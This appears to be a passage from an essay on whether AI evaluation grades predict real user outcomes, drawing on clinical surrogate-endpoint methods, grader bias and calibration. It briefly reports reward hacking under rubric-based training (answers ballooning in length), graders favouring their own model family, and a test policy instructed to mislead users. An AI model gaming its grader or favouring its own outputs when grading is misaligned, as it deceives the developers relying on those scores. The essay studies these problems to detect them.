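The FDA has since approved the drug iberdomide because it cleared residual disease. *Iberdomide enters multiple myeloma care* notes that survival results have not yet been reported from the drug's trial in relapsed and refractory patients. So the agency first relied on the new surrogate in the patients for whom the evidence supporting it is most disputed.

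### The same test for AI changes

In *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, applies the method to AI products. He asks when a team can release a change because its offline grade went up, without running an A/B test. Each past change to the product takes the place of a clinical trial, and the team plots the change's effect on the grade against its effect on users in an A/B test.

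Schultzberg argues that a release decision needs evidence that gains in the grade have predicted gains for users. It isn't enough that the grader agrees with experts, that a benchmark ranks different models as people do, or that the grade is related to the outcome within each A/B test. He proves that individual-level and trial-level validity are independent, so a grade can have either one without the other.

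His first construction amounts to four equally likely kinds of change.

| Change | Gain in grade | Effect of each grade point on the outcome | Gain in outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | 2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | 2 | −0.5 | −1 |

In each A/B test, the grade accounts for the change's whole effect on users, so Prentice's independence condition holds exactly. But a gain of 1 or 2 points is as likely to do harm as good. The value of a grade point differs from change to change, and that difference could not be detected from a single test, however much data it had.

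In the second construction, which is the reverse, every change moves the average grade and the average outcome by the same amount, but within each version a user's grade and outcome vary for unrelated reasons. Grades therefore can't predict which users of a version will do well, and Prentice's condition fails. A change's effect on the average grade still predicts perfectly whether the change will help. A developer therefore shouldn't discard a rubric just because grades on single conversations predict outcomes poorly.

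This matters because developers often have no individual-level data, meaning conversations with both a grade and an outcome. They grade answers to a stored set of test questions, while the outcomes come from users who asked something else. Trial-level validation still works because it needs only the average effect on the grade and the average effect on the outcome.

### How noise hides a good grade

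Schultzberg works through an invented example of an AI support agent. The grade is the percentage of sampled replies that resolve a customer's problem correctly under company policy. The true outcome is the percentage of problems that stay resolved for seven days, with no transfer to a human and no second contact. The team has records of 200 past changes. All figures are in percentage points.

| | Effect on the grade | Effect on true resolution |
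|---|---|---|
| Average change | +0.5 | +0.05 |
| Standard deviation of the true effects | 2 | 0.3 |
| Standard error of each estimate | 1 | 0.3 |

He sets the true R-squared at 0.6. The team can't see true effects, however, only estimates with errors in them, and the errors spread the points out in both directions. The true grade effects have a variance of 4 and the errors add 1, so only 80% of the variation the team sees is real. For resolution, the true variance and the error variance are both 0.09, so half is real. The R-squared on the team's plot will therefore be close to

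$$0.8 \times 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.24.$$

A team that plotted its records and found an R-squared of 0.24 might well abandon a useful grade. To avoid this, the team can subtract the known error variances before computing R-squared. In simulations with 200 changes, this removed most of the bias, but the corrected figure was still uncertain. It was typically off by about 0.17 when the true R-squared was 0.5 and the errors were as large as the real variation.

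Bujkiewicz and colleagues give the same advice for drug trials. They consider unweighted regression unsuitable because it ignores these errors. Weighting each trial by the precision of its outcome is better but still ignores the error in the surrogate.

The correction can also overstate how well a grade predicts the outcome. It assumes that the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, which is plausible if the test questions and the A/B test use different data. If the team grades the same conversations it uses to measure resolution, an unusually easy batch of customers raises both estimates. With a correlation of 0.3 between the errors, Schultzberg's corrected R-squared is 0.86 instead of 0.6, and with 0.5 it is 0.98.

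A similar error occurs if the team ran A/B tests only on changes that had already passed a check on the grade. The grades of those changes vary so little that subtracting the usual error removes too much. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R-squared of 0.6 is estimated as 1. Many companies' records probably have this flaw, since few teams run an A/B test on a version that did badly offline. His correction requires knowing what the old check was.

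### When to ship, drop or test

Once the team has corrected for noise, it can predict the effect on resolution from a new change's grade. If the observed gain in the grade is $x$, the prediction in the example is

$$m(x) = 0.05 + \frac{0.465}{5}(x - 0.5).$$

Dividing the covariance between the true effects (0.465) by the variance of the grade effects, including their error (5), gives a slope of about 0.093. Each extra point of grade therefore predicts about 0.093 points of resolution, with a standard deviation of 0.22 around the prediction.

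If a new version gains 2.94 points, the predicted gain in resolution is 0.28 points. Zero lies 1.28 standard deviations below that prediction, which leaves a 10% chance that the change has no benefit or does harm. If the team accepts a 10% risk, 2.94 is its surrogate threshold effect, and it ships any change that gains more. By the same calculation, a change that loses more than 3.02 points has at most a 10% chance of helping, so the team drops it. The team runs an A/B test on anything in between.

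The rule ships 14% of changes, drops 6%, and leaves about 80% to be tested, even though an R-squared of 0.6 is respectable by medical standards. The next table shows the results for weaker and stronger relationships at the same 10% risk.

| True R-squared | Ship above | Shipped | Dropped | Sent to an A/B test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.84 | 3% | 0.4% | 97% |
| 0.6 | 2.94 | 14% | 6% | 80% |
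| 0.9 | 1.85 | 27% | 16% | 57% |

Even a grade with an R-squared of 0.9 is enough to make fewer than half of the decisions. Most changes have small effects, and the risk of getting the direction of a small effect wrong remains high. The grade mainly removes the need to measure the outcome for changes with unusually large effects.

A team can lower the threshold by grading more test questions. Halving the standard error of the new change's grade, which takes about four times as many questions, lowers the threshold from 2.94 to 2.36. Doubling the standard error raises the threshold to 5.18.

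Schultzberg's thresholds assume that the team knows the true averages and variances. A team that has to estimate them may exceed its intended risk. Schultzberg simulated teams that aimed for a 5% risk that a shipped change would fail to help. On average, only about 3% of shipped changes failed to help, but 20% of the teams with 100 past changes went over the 5% limit, as did 13% of those with 200 and 6% of those with 400. In the worst case, nearly 17% of shipped changes failed to help. A cautious team could allow for this by setting a stricter target than it needs.

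The rule also depends on the grader being equally accurate on the old and new versions, and on the team continuing to check outcomes after release. Without those checks, the team would have no outcome data for versions it released based on the grade alone.

### Headlines at Upworthy

Schultzberg then tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a media site famous for headlines designed to attract clicks. Its public archive contains 32,487 experiments in which readers saw different headlines for the same article. He used the part of the archive set aside for exploration, removed tests with faulty randomisation or too few readers, and kept one headline change per test. This left 183 interventions.

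The outcome was the share of readers who clicked. GPT-4o-mini graded each headline five times from 0 to 100 on how clearly it conveyed what readers would get, without holding back the point to make them click. Both measures were precise enough that noise would have lowered the apparent R-squared only to about 68% of its true value.

After correction, R-squared was 0.023. To pass the threshold at 10% risk, a change would have needed to raise the grade by 134 points on a scale that stops at 100, so under the rule, every headline went to an A/B test. Schultzberg couldn't distinguish the relationship from zero in any of the ten headline types, none of which had more than 27 interventions.

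This is weak evidence against rubric grades in general, because the grade was never meant to predict clicks. A headline that gives away the point is clear but may leave readers no reason to open the article. Schultzberg acknowledges the mismatch and suggests that a grade aimed at engagement might do better. The useful finding is that the method shipped nothing when the grade had no predictive value, even though the measurements were good.

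One could also argue that clarity is closer than clicks to what readers want, because a reader who learns the point from the headline loses nothing by not clicking.

### Ten versions of a support agent at Nubank

*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) reports a much better result at Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank with over 100 million customers. Its main example is an AI agent that answers customers asking where their new bank card is. Model graders checked for faults such as failing to look up the delivery data. Customers then rated the service through a transactional net promoter score, a survey after the conversation about whether they would recommend it.

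Gupta and colleagues plot the change in the average failure rate against the change in the customer score and report a "strong positive correlation". The two best versions cut failures by about 20 to 25 points and raised the customer score by about 37. Another version hardly improved either offline or with customers, which suggests that the correlation isn't just the result of both measures improving over time.

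The plot shows ten new versions and the old system, but the text gives no correlation coefficient. If the correlation were 0.9 across ten independent points, the 95% interval for R-squared would run from about 0.4 to 0.95. By Schultzberg's figures, most changes would still need a test if the grade's R-squared were near the bottom of that range.

The points are not independent, either. Gupta and colleagues measure every version against the same old system, and many of the later versions build on earlier ones. Subtracting the same baseline from every version leaves the correlation unchanged, so the plot in effect compares how good the ten versions were. Comparing each version with the one it replaced would be more like a set of drug trials, and would also match the choice the team faces.

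The old system could only look things up in a knowledge base or transfer the customer to a person. Later versions could check deliveries and order replacement cards, so it isn't surprising that graders and customers both noticed. Developers more often want help choosing between two decent versions whose grades differ by a point or two, and they can't make that choice from a plot whose grades span 25 points.

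The team also used the grades to exclude unpromising versions before they reached customers, so the plot can't show whether any of those versions would have done well.

Nubank's other agents give a reason not to carry the line from one product to the next.

| Agent | Fall in failure rate (points) | Gain in customer score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Card delivery | About 20–25 | 37 |
| Debt management | 3.5 | 40 |
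| Credit limits | 15 and 11, on two criteria | 4.5 |

Customer satisfaction rose more for the debt agent than for the card agent, even though the debt agent's grade improved far less. The credit agent's grade improved a good deal, but its customers were only slightly happier. Each agent had its own rubric and starting point, so a one-point change in failure rate isn't directly comparable between rows. Still, predictions based on the card agent's results would have been badly wrong for both of the other agents.

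The customer score is also a surrogate. Gupta and colleagues note that a team can raise it by passing difficult cases to human staff. They therefore also track how many customers get help without a transfer. This measure rose by 29 points for the card agent.

### The surrogate index at Netflix

Netflix has the largest of these tests, with a surrogate much closer to its outcome. It used the surrogate index from the previous section, which the economists Athey, Chetty, Imbens and Kang proposed in 2019. An analyst first uses older data to predict the outcome from several early measures, $S$, and facts known beforehand, $X$. Call that prediction $h(X,S)$. In a new experiment, the analyst computes it for every user and compares the two groups:

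$$\text{predicted effect} = E[h(X,S) \mid \text{new}] - E[h(X,S) \mid \text{old}]$$

As Margueritte and colleagues explain, this method gives the right answer only if the early measures together meet Prentice's condition and predict the outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older data. The first assumption is more plausible with many early measures than with one. Both are assumptions about individual users, and the way to find out whether they hold well enough is to compare predicted effects with real ones across many experiments.

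Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested whether gains in a surrogate predict gains in the outcome at Netflix, in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*. The A/B tests covered changes to the algorithms that personalise what members see, with 1,098 test groups in all. They predicted each member's average outcome over 63 days from the daily values of the same outcome in the first 14 days. The predicted and measured 63-day outcomes led to the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time.

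That figure is less impressive than it looks because most changes had no detectable effect. About 79% of results on the 63-day reading were not statistically significant, so a method that always answered "no effect" would have agreed with it 79% of the time. The published numbers are also slightly inconsistent. About 86.5% of results on the short reading were not significant, which is 7.5 points more than on the 63-day reading, so the two readings can't agree on more than 92.5% of results.

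The launch decisions are more informative. Of the changes that qualified for launch on the short reading, 79% also qualified on the long reading. Of those that qualified on the long reading, 65% also qualified on the short one. No change that qualified on the short reading turned out to be significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues calculate that Netflix would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the missed launches, and two-week tests could free up room for far more than that.

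This is good evidence for using two weeks of an outcome to predict two months of it. Predicting an outcome from a rubric grade is harder. The first 14 days are part of the 63-day average, so chance variation in those days moves both measurements in the same direction. The 14-day data also come from members who were using the changed product, whereas a rubric grade is given to an answer before anyone has acted on it.

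*Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which draws on technology companies' experience, lists cases in which an early reading of the outcome may predict poorly. These include rare one-off events, such as travel bookings, and new products or radical changes to existing ones. Many outcomes that AI developers care about are rare one-off events. For example, someone with a bleed around the brain either gets to hospital in time or doesn't, so there is no early reading of that outcome to take after two weeks.

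### Whether training runs form a class

All of these methods assume that the next intervention resembles the past ones. Schultzberg calls this the strongest assumption in his paper. When Netflix built a later short-term measure, it chose 123 past tests for their similarity to the future tests in which it wanted to use the measure, according to *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025).

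For drugs, similarity mainly means a shared mechanism. Bujkiewicz and colleagues say the ideal evidence is several randomised trials of treatments that share a mechanism, population, surrogate and outcome. Payment agencies advise against assuming that a relationship between surrogate and outcome found for some treatments holds for others. Companies do so anyway when they lack data, as in an assessment of the immunotherapy nivolumab that relied on trials of interferon. Bujkiewicz and colleagues add that a relationship may hold in trials against placebo but fail in trials against another active drug. ALLHAT and LIFE exposed this weakness in blood pressure as a surrogate.

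Pooling different kinds of interventions can produce a correlation that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose that small prompt edits hardly change the grade or the outcome, while new base models raise both a lot. A plot of outcome gains against grade gains then has two clusters, and a line through them fits well even if grade gains don't predict outcome gains within either cluster. In Schultzberg's example, R-squared is zero within each of two classes but 0.81 when they are pooled.

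He also simulated prompt edits with an R-squared of 0.72 and model swaps with an R-squared of 0.02. Combined, they had an R-squared of 0.27, which is accurate for neither. When a team used the combined line to decide on model swaps, 10.6% of the swaps it shipped failed to help, against a target of 5%. A line fitted to the swaps alone would have required a gain of 13.5 points, and the team would have had to test every swap.

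Training runs are harder to classify than drugs. All statins are known to block the same enzyme, but a developer who trains a model on a rubric knows only the data, the settings and the number of steps, not what the model has learned from them. Two runs that follow the same procedure may raise the grade for different reasons, one because the model now gets doses right and the other because it lists more considerations. Statins and torcetrapib are classified separately because they work by different mechanisms, and by that standard these two runs also belong in separate classes.

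A developer can use the grader's verdicts as a partial check by grouping runs according to which criteria account for their gains, provided the groups are fixed before anyone looks at the outcomes. The check is only partial because two models can meet the same criterion with answers that affect users quite differently.

Successive runs also depend on one another. Each usually starts from the last model or responds to its faults, so the tenth run is not a fresh draw from the same population as the first nine. A sensible test is to fit the line on earlier runs and see whether it predicts the outcomes of later ones. Schultzberg proposes a version in which the predictions should match the held-out results on average, and he also suggests checking that the slope is the same in each proposed class. Neither check catches every problem. In one simulation, a hidden fifth of the changes followed a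 weaker relationship. The estimated R-squared was nearly right, but 26% of the shipped changes failed to help, against a target of 10%.

The greatest obstacle is likely to be a shortage of trials. A company might A/B test hundreds of prompt edits, but few companies will have followed users' outcomes through even 15 training runs, the number of trials behind the myeloma result. Bujkiewicz and colleagues describe statistical models that use data from related classes to improve estimates for a class with few trials, without treating the classes as identical. These models need at least three classes and a fairly large number of trials overall, so a developer could use them only after collecting outcome data on prompt edits and other small changes.

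Short runs that repeat one recipe on one base model could reasonably count as a single class unless later results contradict this. A new base model or a rewritten rubric should start a new class. The old relationship between surrogate and outcome might still hold, as it did for HIV viral load across drugs with different mechanisms, but researchers learned that by running trials of those drugs.

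## Checking the grader for errors that favour one model

The shipping rule in the previous section works only if the grader is equally accurate on the old and new versions of a product. Clinical trials have the same requirement for their measurements. An imperfect laboratory test can still be useful, as long as its errors are the same for patients on the drug and on placebo.

### Drug interference and blinded readers

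Before relying on a blood test, a laboratory runs it on samples of known concentration, repeats it on different days and looks for substances that interfere with it. Interference is most harmful when the treatment causes it. Doctors follow multiple myeloma by measuring an abnormal antibody that the cancer cells produce. Daratumumab, a myeloma drug, is also an antibody, and the standard tests can detect it too, so patients whose cancer has cleared may seem to have some left, but only if they took daratumumab. Laboratories have since developed a test that distinguishes the two antibodies.

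Scans need another precaution because people interpret them. A doctor who measures tumours on a scan must often decide whether a borderline change counts as growth. In many cancer trials the doctor knows which treatment the patient is getting, and may unintentionally favour a promising drug. Trial sponsors therefore often send the scans to a central group of radiologists who don't know the treatment.

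A Canadian trial in multiple sclerosis showed how much knowing the treatment can affect an examiner's scores. Two neurologists examined each patient, and only one of them knew which treatment the patient had received. Plasma exchange (a procedure that filters the blood) appeared to help according to the scores of the neurologists who knew, but the other neurologists' scores showed no difference.

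Blinding doesn't always change the result. Blinded central readers in cancer trials often disagree with local doctors about when a patient's tumour grew, yet the two usually produce similar estimates of the drug's benefit. Errors about individual patients have little effect on that estimate if they are equally common, and in the same direction, in both groups.

An AI grader usually gets an answer without the name of the model that wrote it, so it is blinded in the ordinary sense. But models differ in the length, layout and phrasing of their answers, and any of these can affect the grader's accuracy.

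### How unequal errors reverse a result

Schultzberg works out what grader errors do to a comparison between two models. Suppose that every answer is either good or bad, and that the grader passes or fails it. The grader's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of good answers it passes. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of bad answers it fails. If a share $p$ of a model's answers are good, the measured pass rate is

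$$\tilde p = Se\,p + (1 - Sp)(1 - p).$$

The first term counts good answers that pass, and the second counts bad answers that pass by mistake. Write 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. If the grader is equally accurate on both, subtracting one pass rate from the other gives

$$\tilde p_1 - \tilde p_0 = (Se + Sp - 1)(p_1 - p_0).$$

With a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, the factor in front is 0.85, so a true gain of 2 points is measured as 1.7. The measured gain keeps the sign of the true gain, provided the grader does better than chance, and dividing it by 0.85 recovers the true figure. The trial-level R-squared doesn't change if the team has used the same grader in all its past tests. If the grader's accuracy varied from one test to the next for unrelated reasons, the grade will look like a worse predictor than it is.

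When the grader is more accurate on one model than on the other, the difference becomes

$$\tilde p_1 - \tilde p_0 = (Se_0 + Sp_0 - 1)(p_1 - p_0) + (Se_1 - Se_0)\,p_1 - (Sp_1 - Sp_0)(1 - p_1).$$

The last two terms can be large even when the models are equally good. In Schultzberg's example, 65% of the new model's answers are good, compared with 63% of the old model's, but the grader's sensitivity is 3 percentage points lower for the new model's answers. The table shows the calculation for 100 answers from each model.

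| | Old model | New model, same accuracy | New model, 3 points less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 63 | 65 | 65 |
| Good answers that pass | 56.7 | 58.5 | 56.55 |
| Bad answers that pass | 1.85 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| **Measured pass rate** | **58.55%** | **60.25%** | **58.3%** |
| Measured change (points) | | +1.7 | −0.25 |

Here the developer measures a real gain of 2 points as a loss of 0.25. Measuring a real loss as a gain is more dangerous. If the new model were 2 points worse than the old one and the grader were 3 points more sensitive to its answers, the developer would measure a gain of 0.25.

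Developers who get a doubtful result usually run more test questions, which reduces the random error but not the grader's bias. The next table gives the chance that a test will score the better model lower, if the two models' results are independent.

| Test questions per model | Equally accurate grader | Grader 3 points less sensitive to the new model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 55% |
| 10,000 | under 1% | 64% |
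| 100,000 | almost 0% | 87% |

With the biased grader, a bigger test makes the developer more confident of the wrong answer.

A developer who doesn't know the bias can still work out how large it could be. If sensitivity and specificity each differ by no more than 3 points between the models, the bias can't exceed 3 points. A measured loss of 0.25 points could then reflect anything from a true loss of 3.8 points to a true gain of 3.2. Even before allowing for chance, the developer can trust the direction of a measured difference only when it is larger than the maximum bias.

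To remove the bias, the developer needs to have experts label answers from both models, then calculate the grader's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model. In the example, this gives $(0.583 - 0.05)/0.82 = 0.65$ for the new model and $(0.5855 - 0.05)/0.85 = 0.63$ for the old one, which restores the 2-point gain. But for a 3-point gap in sensitivity to be twice its standard error, the sample would have to include about 900 good answers from each model, so experts would have to label roughly 1,400 answers per model, or 2,800 in all.

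The usual evidence for a grader, its average agreement with human graders, doesn't show whether it favours one model. HealthBench's grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, but it could still be too strict with one model and too lenient with another. Schultzberg adds that a change of model may introduce this bias while a small edit to a prompt does not, which is another reason to analyse the two kinds of change separately.

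### Length

Longer answers usually get higher grades, but this may be because they are better. *Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from quality by testing graders on padded answers, which are longer but no better, and on truncated ones, which are shorter and incomplete. Three of the graders favoured the padded answers, while Claude slightly penalised them. All of them usually rated complete answers above truncated ones. So these graders respond to quality, but most of them also give some credit for length alone.

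Graders can favour short answers as well as long ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which are models trained to score answers, on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. One chose the correct solution 81% of the time when it was the concise one, but only 56% when it was the long-winded one. Three others also did better when the correct solution was concise, and the fifth did much better when it was long. A developer therefore needs to find out which length a particular grader favours before correcting for it.

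A good rubric may remove much of a grader's bias towards longer answers. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), longer answers to the same question scored higher with all six graders (median correlations between 0.60 and 0.74), but they also tended to meet more criteria. Padding that met no further criteria did not raise the score. One family of models wrote answers more than twice as long as another's, yet their average scores were almost the same, 0.875 and 0.868. This is encouraging, although the answers were only about 230 to 520 characters long, much shorter than most medical advice from a chatbot.

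Even a grader that applies every criterion correctly can favour long answers if the rubric mostly rewards mentioning things. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training, so comparing a model before and after such training also means comparing short answers with long ones.

Some benchmarks subtract points for length. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) compares each answer's length with the median for ten models' answers, which is 1,151 characters for its standardised cases. Longer answers lose points and shorter ones gain them, except that an answer with a safety-critical error stays at zero. This is fair if the extra text is useless to the reader, but if patients need some of it, the adjustment biases the scores against the model that wrote it.

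Close agreement with human raters doesn't rule out length bias in a grader, because length also influences human raters and the grader could share their bias. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that length affected an AI grader's essay scores less than human raters' scores in one setting and more in another.

### Graders and their own model family

Developers often use their own models as graders, which would be a problem if graders favoured answers from their own model family. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested for this bias using criteria a program can check, such as whether an answer avoids commas or whether code passes a particular test. Twelve models graded their own answers and one another's. For criteria that an answer had failed, the researchers compared how often each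 grader wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models.

GPT-5 was the most accurate grader on the coding tests, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was about 20 times as likely to miss a failure in its own code as in unrelated models' code. This could be because a strong model's few mistakes are hard to spot. When Pombal and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty, the ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, though it was zero in the easiest. The ratio of 20 may overstate the problem, because the bias in a comparison depends on the difference between the two error rates, not their ratio. On the simpler instructions, eleven of the twelve graders favoured their own answers, but the effect was statistically significant for only two.

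No program can check HealthBench's criteria, so the researchers used the majority vote of five graders from different families as the reference. Once its general strictness was accounted for, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points out of 100 higher than the reference did. The largest bias was nearly 11 points, for Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The Llama graders showed no clear preference for their own family. The bias was stronger for penalties than for positive criteria. It was also stronger for criteria about emergency referral, which matters most in the headache example, than for criteria about accuracy.

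A grader's bias towards its own model family is hard to measure, because that family's answers may be better. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare pairs of answers, producing 9,312 verdicts. When they compared each grader's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared heavily biased and Yi unbiased, but this measure closely tracked the quality of each family's answers, with a correlation of 0.95. They then compared how different graders judged the same answers. Yi's answers won 49.7% of the available support from the Yi grader and 42.1% from the other three. By this measure, all four graders favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

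Graders may favour models from their own family because the text is more familiar. Awuni and colleagues found that each grader assigned about twice the probability per word fragment to text from its own family as to text from other families. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. The study used older models and had them compare answers in pairs, a method that Pombal and colleagues found more prone to self-preference than rubric grading. But any developer can copy the design by having graders from several families mark the same answers and checking whether the gap between two models' scores depends on the grader.

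Researchers disagree about how much of this is self-preference. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that graders make more mistakes on hard questions, whoever wrote the answer. It therefore compares a grader's preference for its own wrong answers with its preference for a similarly capable model's wrong answers to the same questions. The cause of the bias matters less for a release decision than for explaining the bias. If a grader misses more of one model's mistakes, the comparison between models is unfair whether the grader favours that model or its mistakes are harder to spot.

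*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the closest AI counterpart to the multiple sclerosis trial. The researchers had models grade selections instead of written answers, so that writing quality and style could not confound the result. Without labels showing who had made each selection, the graders no longer favoured their own. Labelling a selection as the grader's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, whether or not the label was true. Removing model names before grading is therefore worthwhile and takes almost no effort, but it can't remove a familiar style from written answers.

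Another common remedy is to use several graders and take a majority vote. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a panel of graders from five model families reduced self-preference without eliminating it. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) points out that a panel also can't correct errors its members share. In an example from Gehrmann's *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), graders had to decide whether a news article supported its summary. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with each other 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters. Yet a smaller, older model trained on human judgments for this task predicted the human verdicts better than either.

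### Fitting grades to trusted labels

Most developers cannot afford expert labels for every answer, but they may be able to afford some. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) propose a method that uses a few trusted labels to correct a cheap grader, then checks whether the correction still works for each new model.

1. The cheap grader scores all the answers from every model.
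2. A trusted source labels a small random sample of the current model's answers.
3. The developer fits a curve that predicts the trusted label from the grade. The predictions have the same average as the labels, and in the simplest version of the method a higher grade never lowers the prediction.
4. The developer applies the curve to every model's answers and averages the results.
5. For each new model, the trusted source labels a further sample, and the developer tests whether the average prediction error is zero.

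A more flexible version also takes an answer's length into account, which corrects for a grader that favours long answers. In that version, a higher grade can sometimes lower the prediction. The final step works because of a simple identity. If $Y$ is the trusted label, $S$ the grade, $X$ the answer's length and $f$ the fitted curve, then for the new model

$$E[Y] - E[f(S,X)] = E[Y - f(S,X)].$$

The left side is the error in the model's estimated quality, and the right side is the average prediction error, which we can estimate from a sample of labels. This requires less than Prentice's independence condition, because individual predictions can be wrong as long as their errors cancel out.

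Landesberg and Narayan tested the method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people chat with anonymous models. Five "policies", each a model paired with a set of instructions, answered every prompt. GPT-4.1 nano, the cheap grader, gave each answer a single score from 0 to 100 without a rubric. GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels at about 16 times the cost.

| Policy | Description | Result of the check |
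|---|---|---|
| Base | Llama 3.3 70B, told to be helpful | Used to fit the curve |
| Clone | The same, with a different random seed | Passed |
| Premium | The larger Llama 3.1 405B | Passed |
| Prompt variant | Llama 3.3 70B, told to imagine several replies and give the one that would help the user most | Passed |
| Unhelpful | Llama 3.3 70B, told to confuse and mislead the user | Failed, with an average error of −0.31 |

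On a scale from 0 to 1, the corrected grades overstated the quality of the misleading answers by 0.31. Landesberg and Narayan report that the misleading policy still ranked last despite this large error. The correct response to such a failure is to fit a new curve for that model or to give no estimate of its quality.

The next table shows how well the method did on average across tests that used from 500 prompts to the full set, with 5% to 100% of answers labelled. The last two rows leave out the misleading policy.

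| | Raw grades | Corrected grades | Corrected, with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of policies in the right order | 90.9% | 91.8% | 94.4% |
| Typical error in a policy's average (0 to 1) | 0.083 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
| 95% intervals that contain the true average | 0% | about 95% | about 95% |

The correction improved the ranking only a little but made a large difference to the estimates of quality. The intervals around the raw grades never contained the true value because they allowed for chance but not for the grader's bias. The corrected intervals also have to allow for uncertainty in the fitted curve. A method that treated the curve as exact gave 95% intervals that contained the true value only 15% to 52% of the time.

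At the full 5,000 prompts with 5% of answers labelled, the method put 99% of pairs in the right order for $4.05, about a fourteenth of the $55 needed to label everything. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is. Five policies make ten pairs, four of which include the policy told to mislead people. A grader that recognised only that policy and guessed the rest would get 70% right on average. The $4.05 also leaves out the final check. Landesberg and Narayan recommend 50 to 200 labels per policy for this, which at their prices would add between $0.44 and $1.76 for the four new policies.

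They also tried to save money by reusing the base model's answers, giving more weight to those that another policy was likely to write. This ordered only 47% of pairs correctly, about the same as guessing, because the base model rarely wrote the kinds of answers the other policies typically gave. A developer therefore has to collect new answers from each new model.

An older method corrects pass rates using the grader's sensitivity and specificity, as in the worked example. On 9,999 comparisons between pairs of answers, Landesberg and Narayan's curve had a typical error of 0.004, compared with 0.061 for the older method, which ignores the difference between a narrow pass and a clear one. But the curve works only if the labelled sample resembles the rest of the cases. When they fitted it to a sample in which one outcome made up 30% of cases instead of about half, its estimates were off by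 0.14, while the older method was hardly affected. A developer who fits the curve mainly to complaints or difficult cases could therefore make the grades less accurate.

Passing the final check is weaker evidence than failing it. If the errors on single answers had a standard deviation of 0.2, the average error would have a margin of error of about 0.06 with 50 labels and 0.03 with 200. A model could easily pass while its grades were 2 points (0.02) too high, which is as large as the true gain in Schultzberg's example. Errors can also cancel out in the average, for example if the grader scores answers to urgent questions too high and answers to routine ones too low. Landesberg and Narayan suggest separate checks for important groups, each of which needs its own labels.

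The most important limitation is that the trusted labels came from GPT-5, which worked from the same instructions as the cheap grader. The experiment therefore shows that one model's grades can predict another's. If both models gave too much credit to confident answers, the check would not reveal it. All five policies were Llama models, so the experiment also couldn't show whether two graders from OpenAI would both favour OpenAI's own models.

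A smaller experiment on computer code used a better label: whether the code passed its tests when run. GPT-4o-mini predicted whether 974 samples from each policy would pass. The policy that wrote deliberately faulty code failed the check, as it should. So did GPT-4o-mini's own code, which the corrected grades overrated by 6.5 points. This could reflect self-preference, or the grader may have missed mistakes typical of weaker models, since GPT-4o-mini was a weaker programmer than the model used to fit the curve. For the two policies that passed the check, the correction reduced the typical error by 18% with 49 labels and by 60% with 244 labels.

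Developers of medical chatbots could run the same check before release if they used physicians' verdicts as the trusted labels. Using patients' outcomes instead would mean waiting until some users had acted on the new model's answers.

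## What training against the grade does to it

A drug stays the same throughout its trial, but training keeps changing a model in whatever direction raises the grade. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud and colleagues) describes a medical training run in which the grader marked about a million answers over some 475 training steps. If optimizing for a surrogate weakens its link to the outcome, medicine's experience with drugs may be a poor guide to AI training.

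### Drug developers also select by surrogate

Drug development resembles training against a grade more than it first appears, because developers also select for high scores. Chemists screen thousands of compounds in laboratory tests and modify the ones that score best. Companies then pick doses by their effect on a surrogate in small early trials, and often pick the endpoint too. CAST tested encainide and flecainide partly because, in its pilot study, each had suppressed extra heartbeats in about four patients in five, more than the other two drugs tried. The investigators had used the surrogate to choose among four candidates, and two of the drugs they chose turned out to increase deaths.

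If developers select treatments by their effect on a surrogate, trials with surrogate endpoints should report larger effects than trials that measure what patients care about, and they do. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* (Ciani et al., 2013) compared 84 surrogate trials with 101 trials that measured patient-relevant outcomes, all published in leading journals in 2005 and 2006. On average, treatment cut the odds of a bad result by 49% in the surrogate trials and by 24% in the others. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* cites an earlier review of 324 cardiovascular trials, in which those with surrogate outcomes were also more likely to favour the treatment. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* cites a review of 626 randomised trials, 17% of which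 had a surrogate as the main outcome. Only a third of those discussed whether the surrogate was valid.

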